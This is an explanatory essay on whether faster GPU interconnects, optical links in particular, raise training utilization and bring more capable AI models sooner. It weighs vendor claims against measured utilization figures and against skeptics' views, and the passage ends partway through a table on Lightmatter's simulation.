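# How faster AI infrastructure could shorten timelines to more capable models

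## The argument and the quantities it depends on

Companies train large AI models on clusters of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that work together on one model for weeks or months. Each chip computes part of a result, sends it to other chips, and needs their parts before it can continue. The links and switches that carry this data make up the interconnect. A chip does no useful work while it waits for the interconnect, so waiting wastes computing capacity that its owner has paid for.

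Faster interconnects have therefore become a large business, especially links that carry data as light through glass fibre instead of as current through copper. Some of the people who build them, and some who forecast AI progress, expect them not only to lower costs but also to bring more capable models sooner. This second effect is called shortening timelines, where a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability.

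The argument consists of four claims:

1. Chips in a training cluster lose a substantial share of their time to communication.
2. Faster links recover much of that time.
3. Developers turn the recovered time into more training compute, which is the total arithmetic that goes into training a model.
4. More training compute brings a given capability earlier than it would otherwise have come.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Chips might sit idle for reasons unrelated to the network, or network links might improve in a way that hardly matters. A developer might keep the savings or use the freed chips to serve customers instead of training a larger model. A larger training run might produce a model only slightly better than the last one.

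### Why training takes many chips

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts the parameters in steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions were, work backward to find how each parameter should change, and update it. The next step uses the updated parameters, so it cannot begin until the chips have shared their results.

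Training computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. According to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, from the research institute Epoch AI, training the original 2017 Transformer, the design behind most current language models, took 8 GPUs 12 hours. Training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took around 16,000 GPUs around two months. A single GPU of the same type would have needed more than 2,600 years, even if the model had fit in its memory.

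Developers have little room to lengthen their training runs. Epoch AI notes that runs rarely exceed six months, because the hardware and software would be out of date by the end. To use more compute, developers therefore need faster chips and more of them, and using more chips on one run means moving more data between them every second. Developers can divide a run among chips in several ways, each with its own pattern of traffic, but all of them require the chips to exchange data.

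### Bandwidth and latency

The speed of a link depends on its bandwidth, which is the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency, which is the delay before even the smallest message arrives. A link can be excellent on one measure and terrible on the other. A lorry carrying a thousand 20-terabyte disks on a ten-hour drive delivers about 4.4 terabits per second, more than most network cables carry, but the first byte takes ten hours to arrive. With an old telegraph wire, the first dot arrives almost at once, but a book takes days to send.

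Engineers often estimate the time for a transfer with a simple formula, the Hockney model:

time = latency + (size of message × time per byte)

*Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula and gives typical bandwidths and latencies for the two kinds of network in a cluster. Within a group of GPUs joined by the fastest links, such as the 72 in one Nvidia NVL72 rack, each GPU has more than 12.8 terabits per second of bandwidth and a latency of 100 to 250 nanoseconds. Across the wider cluster, each GPU has 1.6 terabits per second and a latency of 2 to 10 microseconds.

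"Faster links" can mean higher bandwidth or lower latency, and which helps more depends on the size of the messages the chips send one another. Suppose the wider network has a latency of 5 microseconds. A one-gigabyte message then takes about 5 milliseconds, nearly all of it transfer time, so doubling the bandwidth roughly halves the total. Doubling the bandwidth saves only half a percent on a ten-kilobyte message, because latency accounts for nearly all of the 5.05 microseconds it takes. Epoch AI judged latency a negligible factor for the training runs of 2024. It also found that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware, which matters for much larger runs.

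### The compute identity

Four factors determine how much arithmetic goes into a model:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × duration**

Peak speed is the manufacturer's quoted maximum for one chip, in FLOP per second. Utilization is the share of that peak the run achieves on useful work. Engineers often report it as model FLOP utilization (MFU).

As a round-number example, a training run might use 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay that forecasts the growth of AI compute, estimates that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that the whole system costs $4–5 billion. The example assumes that utilization is 40 percent and that faster links raise it to 50 percent.

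| Case | Chips | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Utilization | Duration | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing links | 100,000 | 10¹⁵ | 40% | 100 days | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Faster links, same duration | 100,000 | 10¹⁵ | 50% | 100 days | 4.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Faster links, same compute | 100,000 | 10¹⁵ | 50% | 80 days | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

Utilization is the factor that faster links change directly. The developer can use the gain to make the run 25 percent larger or to finish it 20 days sooner. It would have needed another 25,000 chips, at a cost of $1 billion or more, to get the larger run by buying hardware.

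Links can also affect the number of chips, though less directly. A better network keeps utilization from collapsing in a very large cluster, and it may also free electricity for more chips. In Tom's Hardware's *Inside optical and the battle for scale*, Polina Bayvel, a professor of optical networks at University College London, says networking uses about 20 percent of a data center's energy and GPUs use the rest. By her figures, cutting the network's energy use to zero would leave room for 25 percent more GPUs, so the real gain from saving energy must be smaller.

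GPU utilization could rise a lot, based on the reported figures. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises an essay by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level GPU software. It reports that leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20 percent utilization. The Information, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, reported about 11 percent at Elon Musk's xAI, which had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs.

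These utilization percentages depend on the number format, because a chip's peak speed is higher when it uses fewer bits per number. In an announcement quoted by the compute forecaster Vladimir Nesov, Meta reported 390 trillion FLOP per second per GPU for its Llama 4 Behemoth model, using 32,000 GPUs and an 8-bit format called FP8. If the chips were H100s, that is about 20 percent of their FP8 peak but 39 percent of their peak in the older 16-bit format. A developer that switches from the 16-bit format to FP8 can therefore speed up its run even though its utilization falls.

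Low utilization can have causes other than the network. Chips also wait for their own memory, for slower chips and for repairs after a failure, and poorly written software wastes time even on a perfect network. A figure of 11 percent could equally result from a bad interconnect or from software that uses a good one badly.

### Who makes the argument

The makers of optical links make this argument most forcefully. Lightmatter, the American company where Bernadskiy and colleagues work, had raised $850 million by 2024, when it reached a valuation of $4.4 billion. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* asserts that GPUs spend "the majority of their time waiting for data", but gives no measurement to support this. The claim may well be true if it includes time spent waiting for data from the chip's own memory, but a faster link to the next chip would not shorten that wait.

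Nick Harris, Lightmatter's chief executive, told Tom's Hardware that latency and bandwidth limit AI systems. According to Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit*, he argued on stage in Santa Clara that the next thousandfold leap in AI performance would come from interconnects rather than GPUs. The abstract of another Harris talk, in *Reinventing the Physical Layer*, describes a hundredfold increase in bandwidth and "single-brain" data centers of a million chips, and cites simulations for the effect on training time.

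Bernadskiy and colleagues make the argument more carefully. Using an analytical model, they estimate that training takes 1.6 to 2.7 times as long on an electrical network as on Lightmatter's optical one, with 32,768 GPUs in both cases. By the compute identity, the 2.7-fold difference is possible only if the electrical cluster runs at no more than 37 percent of peak. That is easy to believe given reported utilization, but the comparison is a vendor's calculation about hardware that was not yet on sale.

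An argument about timelines also depends on when the links arrive, and sources give different dates for Lightmatter's co-packaged optics, which place the optical parts in the same package as the chip. Converge Digest listed them for 2026, Lightmatter's roadmap puts them in 2027, and Tom's Hardware says the company expects to ship in 2028. These dates may refer to different products or milestones.

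Researchers who model the limits of scaling, and who do not sell links, support part of the argument. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a three-month training run could become before data movement reduced utilization. With the technology of the time, they put that point at about 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the largest run then known. In their model, communication becomes a severe constraint mainly for runs far larger than those of 2024, so the result gives less support to the idea that links were already holding models back.

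Forecasters who treat compute as the driver of progress also care about the interconnect because it can let companies serve larger models after training, which the compute identity does not capture. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov considers Nvidia's planned NVL576, which has a much larger group of chips joined by fast links than the NVL72. He expects companies to complete most of its installation only in 2029, and expects it to let a company such as OpenAI serve flagship models of the next size to all its users.

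### Who doubts it, and where

Fu accepts that chips run far below their peak, but he doubts that links are the main remedy. He expects the gains to come from designing software and hardware together and from shorter number formats. A notice for one of his talks, HumanX's *Building for compute that doesn't exist yet but almost does*, lists three sources of growth: clusters ten times larger, chips two to three times faster, and efficiency gains of threefold or more. These correspond to the first three factors of the compute identity. Multiplied together, they give growth of 60 to 90 times, of which utilization contributes a factor of perhaps 3.

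Some evidence supports his view of software. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* treats rising utilization on fixed hardware as the mark of software progress, and cites a DeepSeek model on an AMD chip whose throughput rose 110-fold in 26 days. That case concerns answering users rather than training, and the first version was evidently very slow, so a mature training run is unlikely to improve by a similar factor. It does show how much time can be lost for reasons other than the network. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, similarly credits the largest gains to designing the model, the software and the chip together.

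Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, is more pessimistic. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) prompted a debate with Fu on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), where Dettmers described moving data to and from memory as a physical constraint on progress. If he is right about where the bottleneck lies, faster links between chips recover only part of the lost time. Epoch AI comes to the related conclusion that, for very large runs, raising the limit even tenfold through hardware would require improving memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency together.

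Glenn Lockwood, who helped design training clusters at Microsoft and now works at the data-storage company VAST, disputes the claim that recovered time becomes more training compute. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) reports, from profiles of a couple of dozen production runs, that developers now prefer training moderately sized models in hours or days to training enormous ones for months. They would then use a speed-up to finish runs sooner, as in the last row of the table. I think this weakens the claim less than it seems to.

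Shorter training runs let a developer discover within hours that a design has failed and try another, so more capable models could still arrive earlier even if no single run gets larger. Spreading a moderately sized model over more chips gives each chip less arithmetic to do per message, which makes the network matter more.

Other savings may not go towards training at all. Bayvel expects operators to use any energy saved by optics to run more chips ("It's to stick another 1,000 GPUs in"), which supports the argument only if those chips train models. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) describes inference, the running of finished models for users, as the dominant AI workload. The paper, three of whose four authors also worked on Lightmatter's training paper, simulates how much sooner a model starts to answer. Optical links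 that operators buy to speed up answers might add little to training compute.

Lockwood also disputes that more compute still brings better models. His main example is the very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 and withdrew within months. A reasoning model that he believes needed a smaller machine won far more praise. OpenAI disclosed little about the hardware behind the reasoning model, and Lockwood infers its size from release dates and from what Microsoft did not announce. He describes the talk as part fact, part extrapolation and part editorial. The contrast suggests that training method can matter more than scale in a given year, but it does not show that scale has stopped helping.

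### A modest claim and a strong one

The claim that faster links shorten timelines can mean two things. The more modest version is that faster links bring a given level of capability some months earlier, because available compute jumps once and then grows at the same rate as before. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. At that pace, the 25 percent gain in the worked example equals a little under two months of growth.

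The strong claim is that faster links raise the pace of progress, so that the lead over the old trend widens every year. Higher utilization cannot keep widening the lead, because utilization cannot exceed 100 percent. A training run at 20 percent could gain at most a factor of five, about one year's growth on Epoch AI's figures, and no real cluster would get all of it. The same limit applies to Harris's thousandfold leap if he means training compute. Going from xAI's 11 percent to 100 percent would supply a factor of nine, and more or faster chips would have to supply the remaining factor of about 110.

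Better links could still have a lasting effect by keeping growth from slowing. If clusters were about to reach the size at which communication lowers utilization, better links would let developers keep adding chips at the same rate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph accept this possibility, but they say better links may allow no more than a hundredfold increase in the size of a run, or about three years of growth at the 4.2-fold annual rate they assume. Developers would also have to pay for those chips, and *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that on the recent trend a single training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion by 2030.

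## How communication slows a training run

Chips in a training cluster exchange data many times in every step, but only some of those exchanges make them wait. How long they wait depends on how the developer divides the work among them and whether they have other arithmetic to do while the data is in transit.

Each training step starts with a forward pass through the model's layers, followed by a backward pass from the last layer to the first. In the backward pass, the chips calculate each parameter's gradient, which measures how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. Each chip processes only part of the batch, so the chips exchange their gradients and average them before they update the parameters.

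Developers measure a batch in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic, because the chips calculate how the error depends both on a layer's parameters and on its inputs. Together, the two passes take about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, gives enough detail to estimate how long one training step took. The largest model had 405 billion parameters and each step covered 16 million tokens, so a step needed about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each of the 16,384 GPUs performed about 400 trillion FLOP per second, so a step took about six seconds. A delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters if it happens once per step, but a thousand such delays, one after another, would add a few seconds to each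 six-second step.

### Four ways to split the work

In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different part of the batch and share gradients once per step. Many developers use a sharded version, in which each chip stores only a slice of the parameters and collects the rest from other chips shortly before using them. Sharding saves memory but adds transfers to the forward pass.

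Tensor parallelism divides the matrix multiplications inside each layer across chips. Each chip gets only a partial result, so the chips must combine their results after every one or two multiplications.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a different block of consecutive layers. Each chip sends its output to the chip with the next block, and gradients travel in the opposite direction during the backward pass.

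Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and send each token through a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so in every layer each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results then go to the next layer.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive how much data each method moves. In the table, P is the number of parameters, b the number of tokens per step, L the number of layers, d the number of values that represent one token between layers, and n the number of ways the developer splits the work. A "word" is a single number. The example model has 80 billion parameters, 100 layers and d = 10,000. It processes 16 million tokens per step, with the work split eight ways.

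| Method | When chips communicate | Words moved per step, all chips together | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Once per step | 2P(n − 1) | 1.1 trillion |
| Pipeline | At each boundary between blocks of layers | 2bd(n − 1) | 2.2 trillion |
| Expert | In every layer | 2bd(L − 1)(n − 1)/n | 28 trillion |
| Tensor | After every one or two multiplications | 4bdL(n − 1) | 450 trillion |

The expert formula assumes that each token goes to one expert per layer, but many models use several. The tensor formula holds for small n. For the same n, tensor parallelism moves 2L times as much data as pipeline parallelism, or 200 times as much in the example.

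Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism on their fastest links. Meta split each layer among the eight GPUs of one server, then used a 16-way pipeline and 128 copies of the model across the slower network, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. Combining methods keeps traffic down because, as Epoch AI explains, each method's traffic grows roughly with the number of ways it splits the work, while the number of chips grows with the product of those numbers.

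The developer Reflection made a similar choice for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters. It kept both tensor and expert traffic inside racks of 72 GPUs, where each GPU has about 18 times as much bandwidth as it has between racks (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). *Piper* (2026), a paper on training mixture-of-experts models, found that the bandwidth of the all-to-all exchange between experts fell sharply as soon as it involved more than one server. Larger groups of chips joined by fast links would let developers spread a layer over more chips without this loss of bandwidth.

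### What it costs to average a gradient

Suppose N chips each hold their own value for one word of the gradient, and all of them need the total. A chip can send its value to another chip, which adds its own and passes the sum on. Collecting all N values into one total takes at least N − 1 messages, and sending that total to the other N − 1 chips takes another N − 1. If these 2(N − 1) messages are spread evenly across the chips, each chip receives 2(N − 1)/N words for each word of gradient.

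Chips can reach this minimum by splitting the work. For example, four chips in a ring can each divide their gradient into quarters. They pass partial sums around the ring, each chip adding its own values, and after three transfers each chip holds the finished total for one quarter. Three more transfers carry the finished quarters to every chip. In total, each chip receives six quarters, or 1.5 words for each word in the gradient, which matches the formula. The chips can then divide by N to get the average without sending more messages.

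In a ring exchange among 128 chips, each chip sends 1.98 times the size of the gradients. This multiple never exceeds 2, so adding copies of the model hardly raises the traffic per chip. But more copies lengthen the chain of transfers around the ring, and every transfer adds latency. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues tested ring exchanges on clusters of 4 to 512 servers and found that latency soon became the limit (*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, 2024). Switches that add the gradients inside the network can roughly halve the traffic to each chip.

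In Meta's run, the tensor and pipeline splits assigned each GPU 1/128 of the model, or about 3.2 billion parameters. Meta's software summed gradients as 4-byte numbers. If it sent back the updated parameters as 2-byte numbers, each GPU received about 19 gigabytes per step. Receiving that much data takes about 0.4 seconds at the network's full 400 gigabits per second, or 6 percent of the six-second step.

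### Hiding transfers behind arithmetic

Even that 6 percent need not slow the run, because a GPU can transfer data and do arithmetic at the same time. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so a GPU can send that layer's gradient while it works on the preceding layer. In the forward pass, it can fetch the next layer's parameters while it works on the current one. Only communication that runs without simultaneous computation, which Fernandez and colleagues call exposed communication, makes the run longer.

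Communication in tensor parallelism is harder to hide because the next multiplication needs the combined result of the last one. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024) describes how ByteDance handled this. Its software cut large multiplications into chunks and transferred data for one chunk while the chip computed another. It also separated sending from receiving in the pipeline, so a slow incoming message no longer held up an outgoing one. In a test on 256 GPUs, these changes and better overlap in data parallelism raised utilization from 53.3 to 59.5 percent, a 12 percent speed-up with no new hardware.

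If a layer needs 8 milliseconds of arithmetic and a transfer running at the same time takes 10, the chip sits idle for 2 milliseconds, a fifth of the total. Doubling the bandwidth cuts the transfer to 5 milliseconds and eliminates the wait. Doubling the chip's speed instead cuts the arithmetic to 4 milliseconds, but the layer still takes 10 because the chip then waits 6 milliseconds for the transfer. A link that is nearly fast enough for one generation of chips can therefore cancel most of the speedup from the next.

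Overlapping communication with computation also requires spare capacity on each GPU, because transfers between GPUs use some of their processing units. Reflection found that one routine occupied so many of these units that transfers stalled. Replacing the routine cut the time per training step by 10 percent.

### The ceiling on the benefit

If exposed communication takes up a share f of a run's time T, removing all of that communication shortens the run to (1 − f)T, a speedup of 1/(1 − f). The last column of the table converts this speedup into months of growth in training compute, based on Epoch AI's figure of four- to fivefold a year. The conversion assumes the developer puts the whole gain into a larger run.

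| Exposed share f | Largest possible speed-up | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11× | About 1 month |
| 0.2 | 1.25× | About 2 months |
| 0.4 | 1.67× | About 4 months |

These speedups are upper limits, because data always takes some time to cross a link. If exposed transfers take up 40% of training time (f = 0.4) and none of them can overlap with arithmetic, doubling the speed of the links gives a speedup of 1/(0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25×, compared with the limit of 1.67×.

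A faster network may not speed up training if the software cannot use the extra bandwidth. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Network the Bottleneck of Distributed Training?*, trained three image-recognition models on 64 of Nvidia's V100 GPUs. The cluster reached only 60 to 72 percent of the speed of 64 independent GPUs, and communication caused most of the loss. More bandwidth helped only up to about 25 gigabits per second. On a network capable of 100 gigabits per second, the software never used more than 32. In a simulation that assumed full use of the network, the cluster exceeded 99 percent of ideal speed.

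Those models were over a thousand times smaller than Meta's, and communication software has improved since, so the percentages are weak evidence about current runs. But communication delays remain a problem. Meta modified Nvidia's communication software for Llama 3 partly because the original sent many small control messages, which is wasteful on a network with latencies of tens of microseconds.

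### Utilization in large runs

Developers rarely publish the exposed share of a run. They more often publish utilization, which puts an upper limit on the exposed share. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) reported an early utilization figure in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, which combined tensor, pipeline and data parallelism in Nvidia's open-source training software. The table compares that figure with later ones, all as a share of the chips' 16-bit peak.

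| Source | Model | GPUs | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues | 1 trillion parameters | 3,072 | 52% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 175 billion | 3,072 | 59.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 175 billion | 12,288 | 55.2% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 405 billion | 8,192 | 43% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 405 billion | 16,384 | 41% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 501 billion, 23 billion active per token | 6,144 | 21% |

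Larger clusters lowered utilization slightly. When ByteDance quadrupled the number of GPUs and kept the batch size the same, utilization fell by about four percentage points. It fell by two points when Meta doubled its cluster, which Meta attributes to the smaller batch each copy of the model received.

Software made a bigger difference. On the same 12,288 GPUs, the open-source Megatron-LM reached 41.2 percent, so ByteDance's version ran 1.34 times as fast. Better overlap accounts for part of the speedup, but ByteDance also changed the design of the model and the method that updates its parameters.

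Fernandez and colleagues found a much steeper decline. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with sharded data parallelism alone and kept the work per GPU constant. As they scaled from 128 to 2,048 H100s, exposed communication grew and the speed per GPU fell by 37 percent. Power draw per GPU fell only from 658 to 620 watts, so the same amount of training used much more electricity.

Much of that loss came from how the work was split. Adding tensor parallelism at 2,048 GPUs raised speed by 53 percent, which brought each GPU back to about 96 percent of its speed in the 128-GPU cluster. A developer who saw only the first result might have bought a faster network when a change of settings could have fixed most of the problem.

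Fernandez and colleagues' comparison of chip generations is better evidence for faster links. With the best settings for each chip, utilization fell from 60 percent on Nvidia's A100 to 41 percent on its successor, the H100, so useful work only about doubled even though peak arithmetic speed more than tripled. The bandwidth of memory and of the links between GPUs in a server rose by only half. The researchers attribute the fall in utilization to exposed communication, whose share rose by about 13 percent.

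The newer runs are consistent with this pattern but don't prove it. Beam's 21 percent utilization on Nvidia's GB300 equals about 470 trillion FLOP per second per GPU. Meta got 400 trillion from the H100, which has less than half the peak speed. Slow links could explain why the GB300 did so little better, but so could the model's mixture-of-experts design, which sends more messages during training and breaks the arithmetic into smaller pieces. Reflection does not publish how much time each cause wasted.

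*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), which describes the training of the Swiss model Apertus, reports that fixed delays in frequent small exchanges between GPUs added up even where bandwidth was sufficient. This complicates Epoch AI's view that latency was negligible in the runs of 2024. After tuning, the 70-billion-parameter version trained on 4,096 GPUs at about 80 percent of the speed that perfect scaling from 32 GPUs would give. Even if communication caused the entire 20 percent loss, removing that loss would make the run at most 1.25 times as fast, though removing any communication delays already present at 32 GPUs would add to the gain.

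### Other reasons that chips fall short of their peak

*Piper* gives a formula that separates the losses within a step:

**utilization = arithmetic efficiency × (1 − pipeline gaps − exposed communication)**

Arithmetic efficiency is the share of peak speed that a chip reaches while it is computing. Suppose it is 70 percent, pipeline gaps take 10 percent of the step, and exposed communication takes 20 percent. Utilization is then 49 percent. Links fast enough to eliminate exposed communication would raise it to 61 percent, because the other losses would remain.

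Memory bandwidth is one reason arithmetic efficiency falls below 100 percent. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers, but its memory supplies only 3.35 terabytes per second. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a matrix needs about 900 rows and columns before the arithmetic takes as long as the memory reads. With smaller matrices, memory reads limit the chip's speed. Splitting a layer among more chips makes the matrices on each chip smaller, so a developer can reach this limit even with excellent links between chips.

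Pipeline gaps occur because the last chips are idle until the first ones finish. Developers shorten the gaps by cutting each batch into m smaller pieces and feeding them in one after another. With S stages, a simple pipeline is idle for (S − 1)/(S − 1 + m) of the time. For 16 stages, that is 48 percent with 16 pieces and 19 percent with 64.

The idle chips are waiting for data that other chips have not yet computed, so an instant link would barely help. Link speed still matters indirectly, because a developer can shorten the idle periods by giving each chip several separate blocks of layers, which requires more messages between chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also describe a schedule that removes the idle periods but uses more memory.

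Chips can spend time on repeated arithmetic, which utilization does not count. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling the performance of machine-learning systems, cites Google's training of PaLM on 6,144 chips. The chips ran at 57.8 percent of peak if all their calculations are counted, but utilization was only 46.2 percent because they recalculated some results instead of storing them. The paper's own simulation of that run assumes that losses other than communication limit the chips to 47 percent of peak, and predicts utilization of about 43 percent. The difference would put exposed communication at about 9 percent of the time, though the paper assumed the 47 percent rather than measuring it.

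Slow chips are easy to mistake for slow network links. During one of ByteDance's runs, utilization gradually fell and the time spent exchanging gradients rose, even though the network was as fast as before. Jiang and colleagues traced the problem to irregular pauses in the software, including automatic memory clean-up, which made some chips start the exchange late while all the others waited. Meta reports that a single slow GPU can hold up thousands of others and often looks like a communication problem.

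Failures add time to a run beyond the training steps. Meta's run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, but it still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training. Faulty GPUs caused most of the unexpected interruptions, and network switches and cables caused 8.4 percent.

Beam's main training run lasted 21.9 days and recovered from interruptions 103 times. Each restart typically took about an hour, mostly because the cluster was slow to regain full speed. This lowered average utilization from 21 to 18 percent. Only 77 percent of the 21.9 days went into steps that Reflection kept, partly because it used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. Multiplying 18 percent by 77 percent gives a utilization of about 14 percent over the whole period. Before the last fifth of the steps, Reflection made fixes such as better fault detection and a different schedule for saving progress. The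 productive share of time rose from 73 to 92 percent, a 26 percent gain that had little to do with the speed of the links.

### Do chips wait for 30 to 50 percent of the time?

People often claim that chips spend 30 to 50 percent of their time waiting for data, and some production measurements come close to that range. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports on five models that a partner company trained on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication took up to 20 percent of the time per step for one model, and up to 27, 43, 53 and 55 percent for the others.

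These figures cover all communication, including any transfers that overlap completely with arithmetic and so add no time. They are also maximums, and may include time spent waiting for slow chips. If no communication overlapped with arithmetic, perfect links would speed up the five jobs by a factor of 1.25 to 2.2. The real gain must be smaller wherever the software overlaps the two.

Utilization also limits how much time chips could have spent waiting for communication, because they cannot exceed their peak speed the rest of the time to make up for it. ByteDance's utilization was 55.2 percent, so its chips could not have waited half the time. Even waiting 30 percent of the time would have required them to run at 79 percent of peak the rest of the time, assuming no pipeline gaps or slow machines. Meta's chips would have needed to run at 82 percent of peak to make up for waiting half the time,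 which is hardly plausible, but only at 59 percent to make up for waiting 30 percent of the time.

A faster network could have sped up Beam's training run a lot or very little. At 21 percent utilization, the chips could have spent half of each step waiting for the network and run at 42 percent of peak for the other half. Eliminating that wait would have doubled the run's speed. But the low utilization could instead have come mainly from small matrices and memory reads, in which case a faster network would barely have helped Reflection.

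## Where faster links help most: mixture-of-experts models, text generation and reinforcement learning

Reflection kept Beam's expert traffic inside racks because the links between racks were much slower. In every large GPU cluster, the fastest links connect only a limited group of GPUs, and optical links could make that group larger. This could help most with training mixture-of-experts models, generating text, and reinforcement learning, which depends on generated text.

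### The fast-link group and its edge

A fast-link group, which engineers call a scale-up domain, is a set of chips that share a cluster's fastest links, such as the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* puts sales of the rack's two current versions, the GB200 and GB300, at 48,000 racks, or about 3.4 million GPUs.

Bandwidth drops sharply outside the rack. In slides for an August 2026 talk, Madhavan and colleagues list 900 gigabytes per second for each GPU inside the rack and 100 outside it. At those speeds, moving a gigabyte to a GPU takes about 1.1 milliseconds from within the same rack and 10 milliseconds from another rack.

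The group ends at the rack mainly because copper carries fast signals only a short way. Bernadskiy and colleagues put the reach of a plain copper cable at about one metre at 224 gigabits per second per lane, and they expect the next doubling of speed to cut that to tens of centimetres. Light in glass fibre travels much further, but Nvidia calculated in 2024 that standard plug-in optical modules would have used 20 kilowatts of a 120-kilowatt rack just to connect its GPUs.

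Chip geometry also limits the links between chips. A chip's computing power grows with its area, but its electrical connections sit along its edges, where they compete for space with the connections to memory. If every GPU connects to every switch, the number of ports on each switch limits the number of GPUs, so a switch with 512 ports can serve at most 512. Google avoids that limit by linking its chips directly to their neighbours in a grid that wraps around at the edges. The grid can include thousands of chips and suits ring exchanges, but messages between distant chips must pass through many others, so traffic between experts can congest it.

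Madhavan and colleagues calculate that over ten years the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 2,358-fold and the bandwidth of their fastest links only 22-fold. That comparison exaggerates the gap because it ignores how much less link capacity shorter numbers need. Lightmatter's chief executive, Nick Harris, credited most of the gain in AI computing to the move from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers, in a keynote summarised in Converge Digest's *PIC Summit USA*. A 4-bit number needs an eighth of the link capacity of a 32-bit one. If chips sent all their data in 4 bits, the links would carry 176 times as many numbers per second as before, and arithmetic would have outpaced them 13-fold instead of 107-fold.

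### Why mixture-of-experts models suffer at the edge

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a small router scores the experts for every token and picks a few, for example 8 out of 256. The chip that holds the token sends a copy of the token's current values to each chosen expert, gets the results back and combines them into a weighted sum. The token can't move on to the next layer, where another router chooses again, until this sum is ready.

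The backward pass repeats both exchanges in the opposite direction, so a model with 120 such layers needs 480 exchanges per training step for each batch of tokens. Most of them occur between two calculations, the second of which depends on the first.

Developers can't place each token next to its experts, because the experts it uses change from token to token and layer to layer. Madhavan and colleagues count between 64 and 896 experts per layer in current models, which typically use 8 to 16 for each token. If the experts occupy more chips than one fast-link group contains, many of the token copies sent to them have to leave the group.

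The model that Bernadskiy and colleagues simulated represents each token by 12,288 values of two bytes each. If a GPU holds 1,000 tokens and sends each to eight experts on other chips, it sends 197 megabytes per layer and receives the same amount back. The two transfers together take about 0.2 milliseconds at the 14.4 terabits per second available within a group of GPUs, and 2 milliseconds at the 1.6 terabits per second available between groups. The experts' arithmetic takes about 0.3 milliseconds at the GPU's peak speed, so software could run most of the communication within a group during the arithmetic, but very little of the communication between groups.

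Developers can reduce the traffic without buying better links. When one chip holds several of a token's experts, the token needs to be sent there only once. The router in DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024, can choose each token's experts from only a limited number of devices. This limit saves bandwidth, but it sometimes keeps a token from reaching the experts best suited to it.

Larger fast-link groups would not eliminate the time spent on expert traffic. Bernadskiy and colleagues cite a study in which this traffic took 47 percent of forward-pass time, even over links of 7.2 terabits per second. Removing it entirely would make the pass at most 1.9 times as fast.

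### Lightmatter's simulation

In his keynote, Harris presented results for 576 GPUs, each with 32 terabits per second of bandwidth. As the number of experts rose from 32 to 256, Lightmatter's optical links made training about 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as a conventional design with several groups of GPUs. The results came from a Lightmatter paper that won the Best Industry Paper award at Hot Interconnects, a conference on computer networks.

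That paper is almost certainly the one by Bernadskiy and colleagues, which has the same bandwidth, range of experts and top figure. However, it has 512 GPUs instead of 576, and its bottom figure is 1.6. The 512 GPUs are one fast-link group in a simulated cluster of 32,768.

The baseline is an electrical network with groups of 144 GPUs and 14.4 terabits per second per GPU, which the researchers regard as the limit of copper. The optical design has both more bandwidth and larger groups. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers also simulated the electrical design with groups of 512. The table converts the results to months of growth in training compute, using Epoch AI's growth rate of four- to fivefold a year.

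| Experts used per token | Speed-up from bandwidth alone | Speed-up from bandwidth and larger groups | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 32 | 1.4× | 1.6× | About 3 months, or 4 with larger groups |
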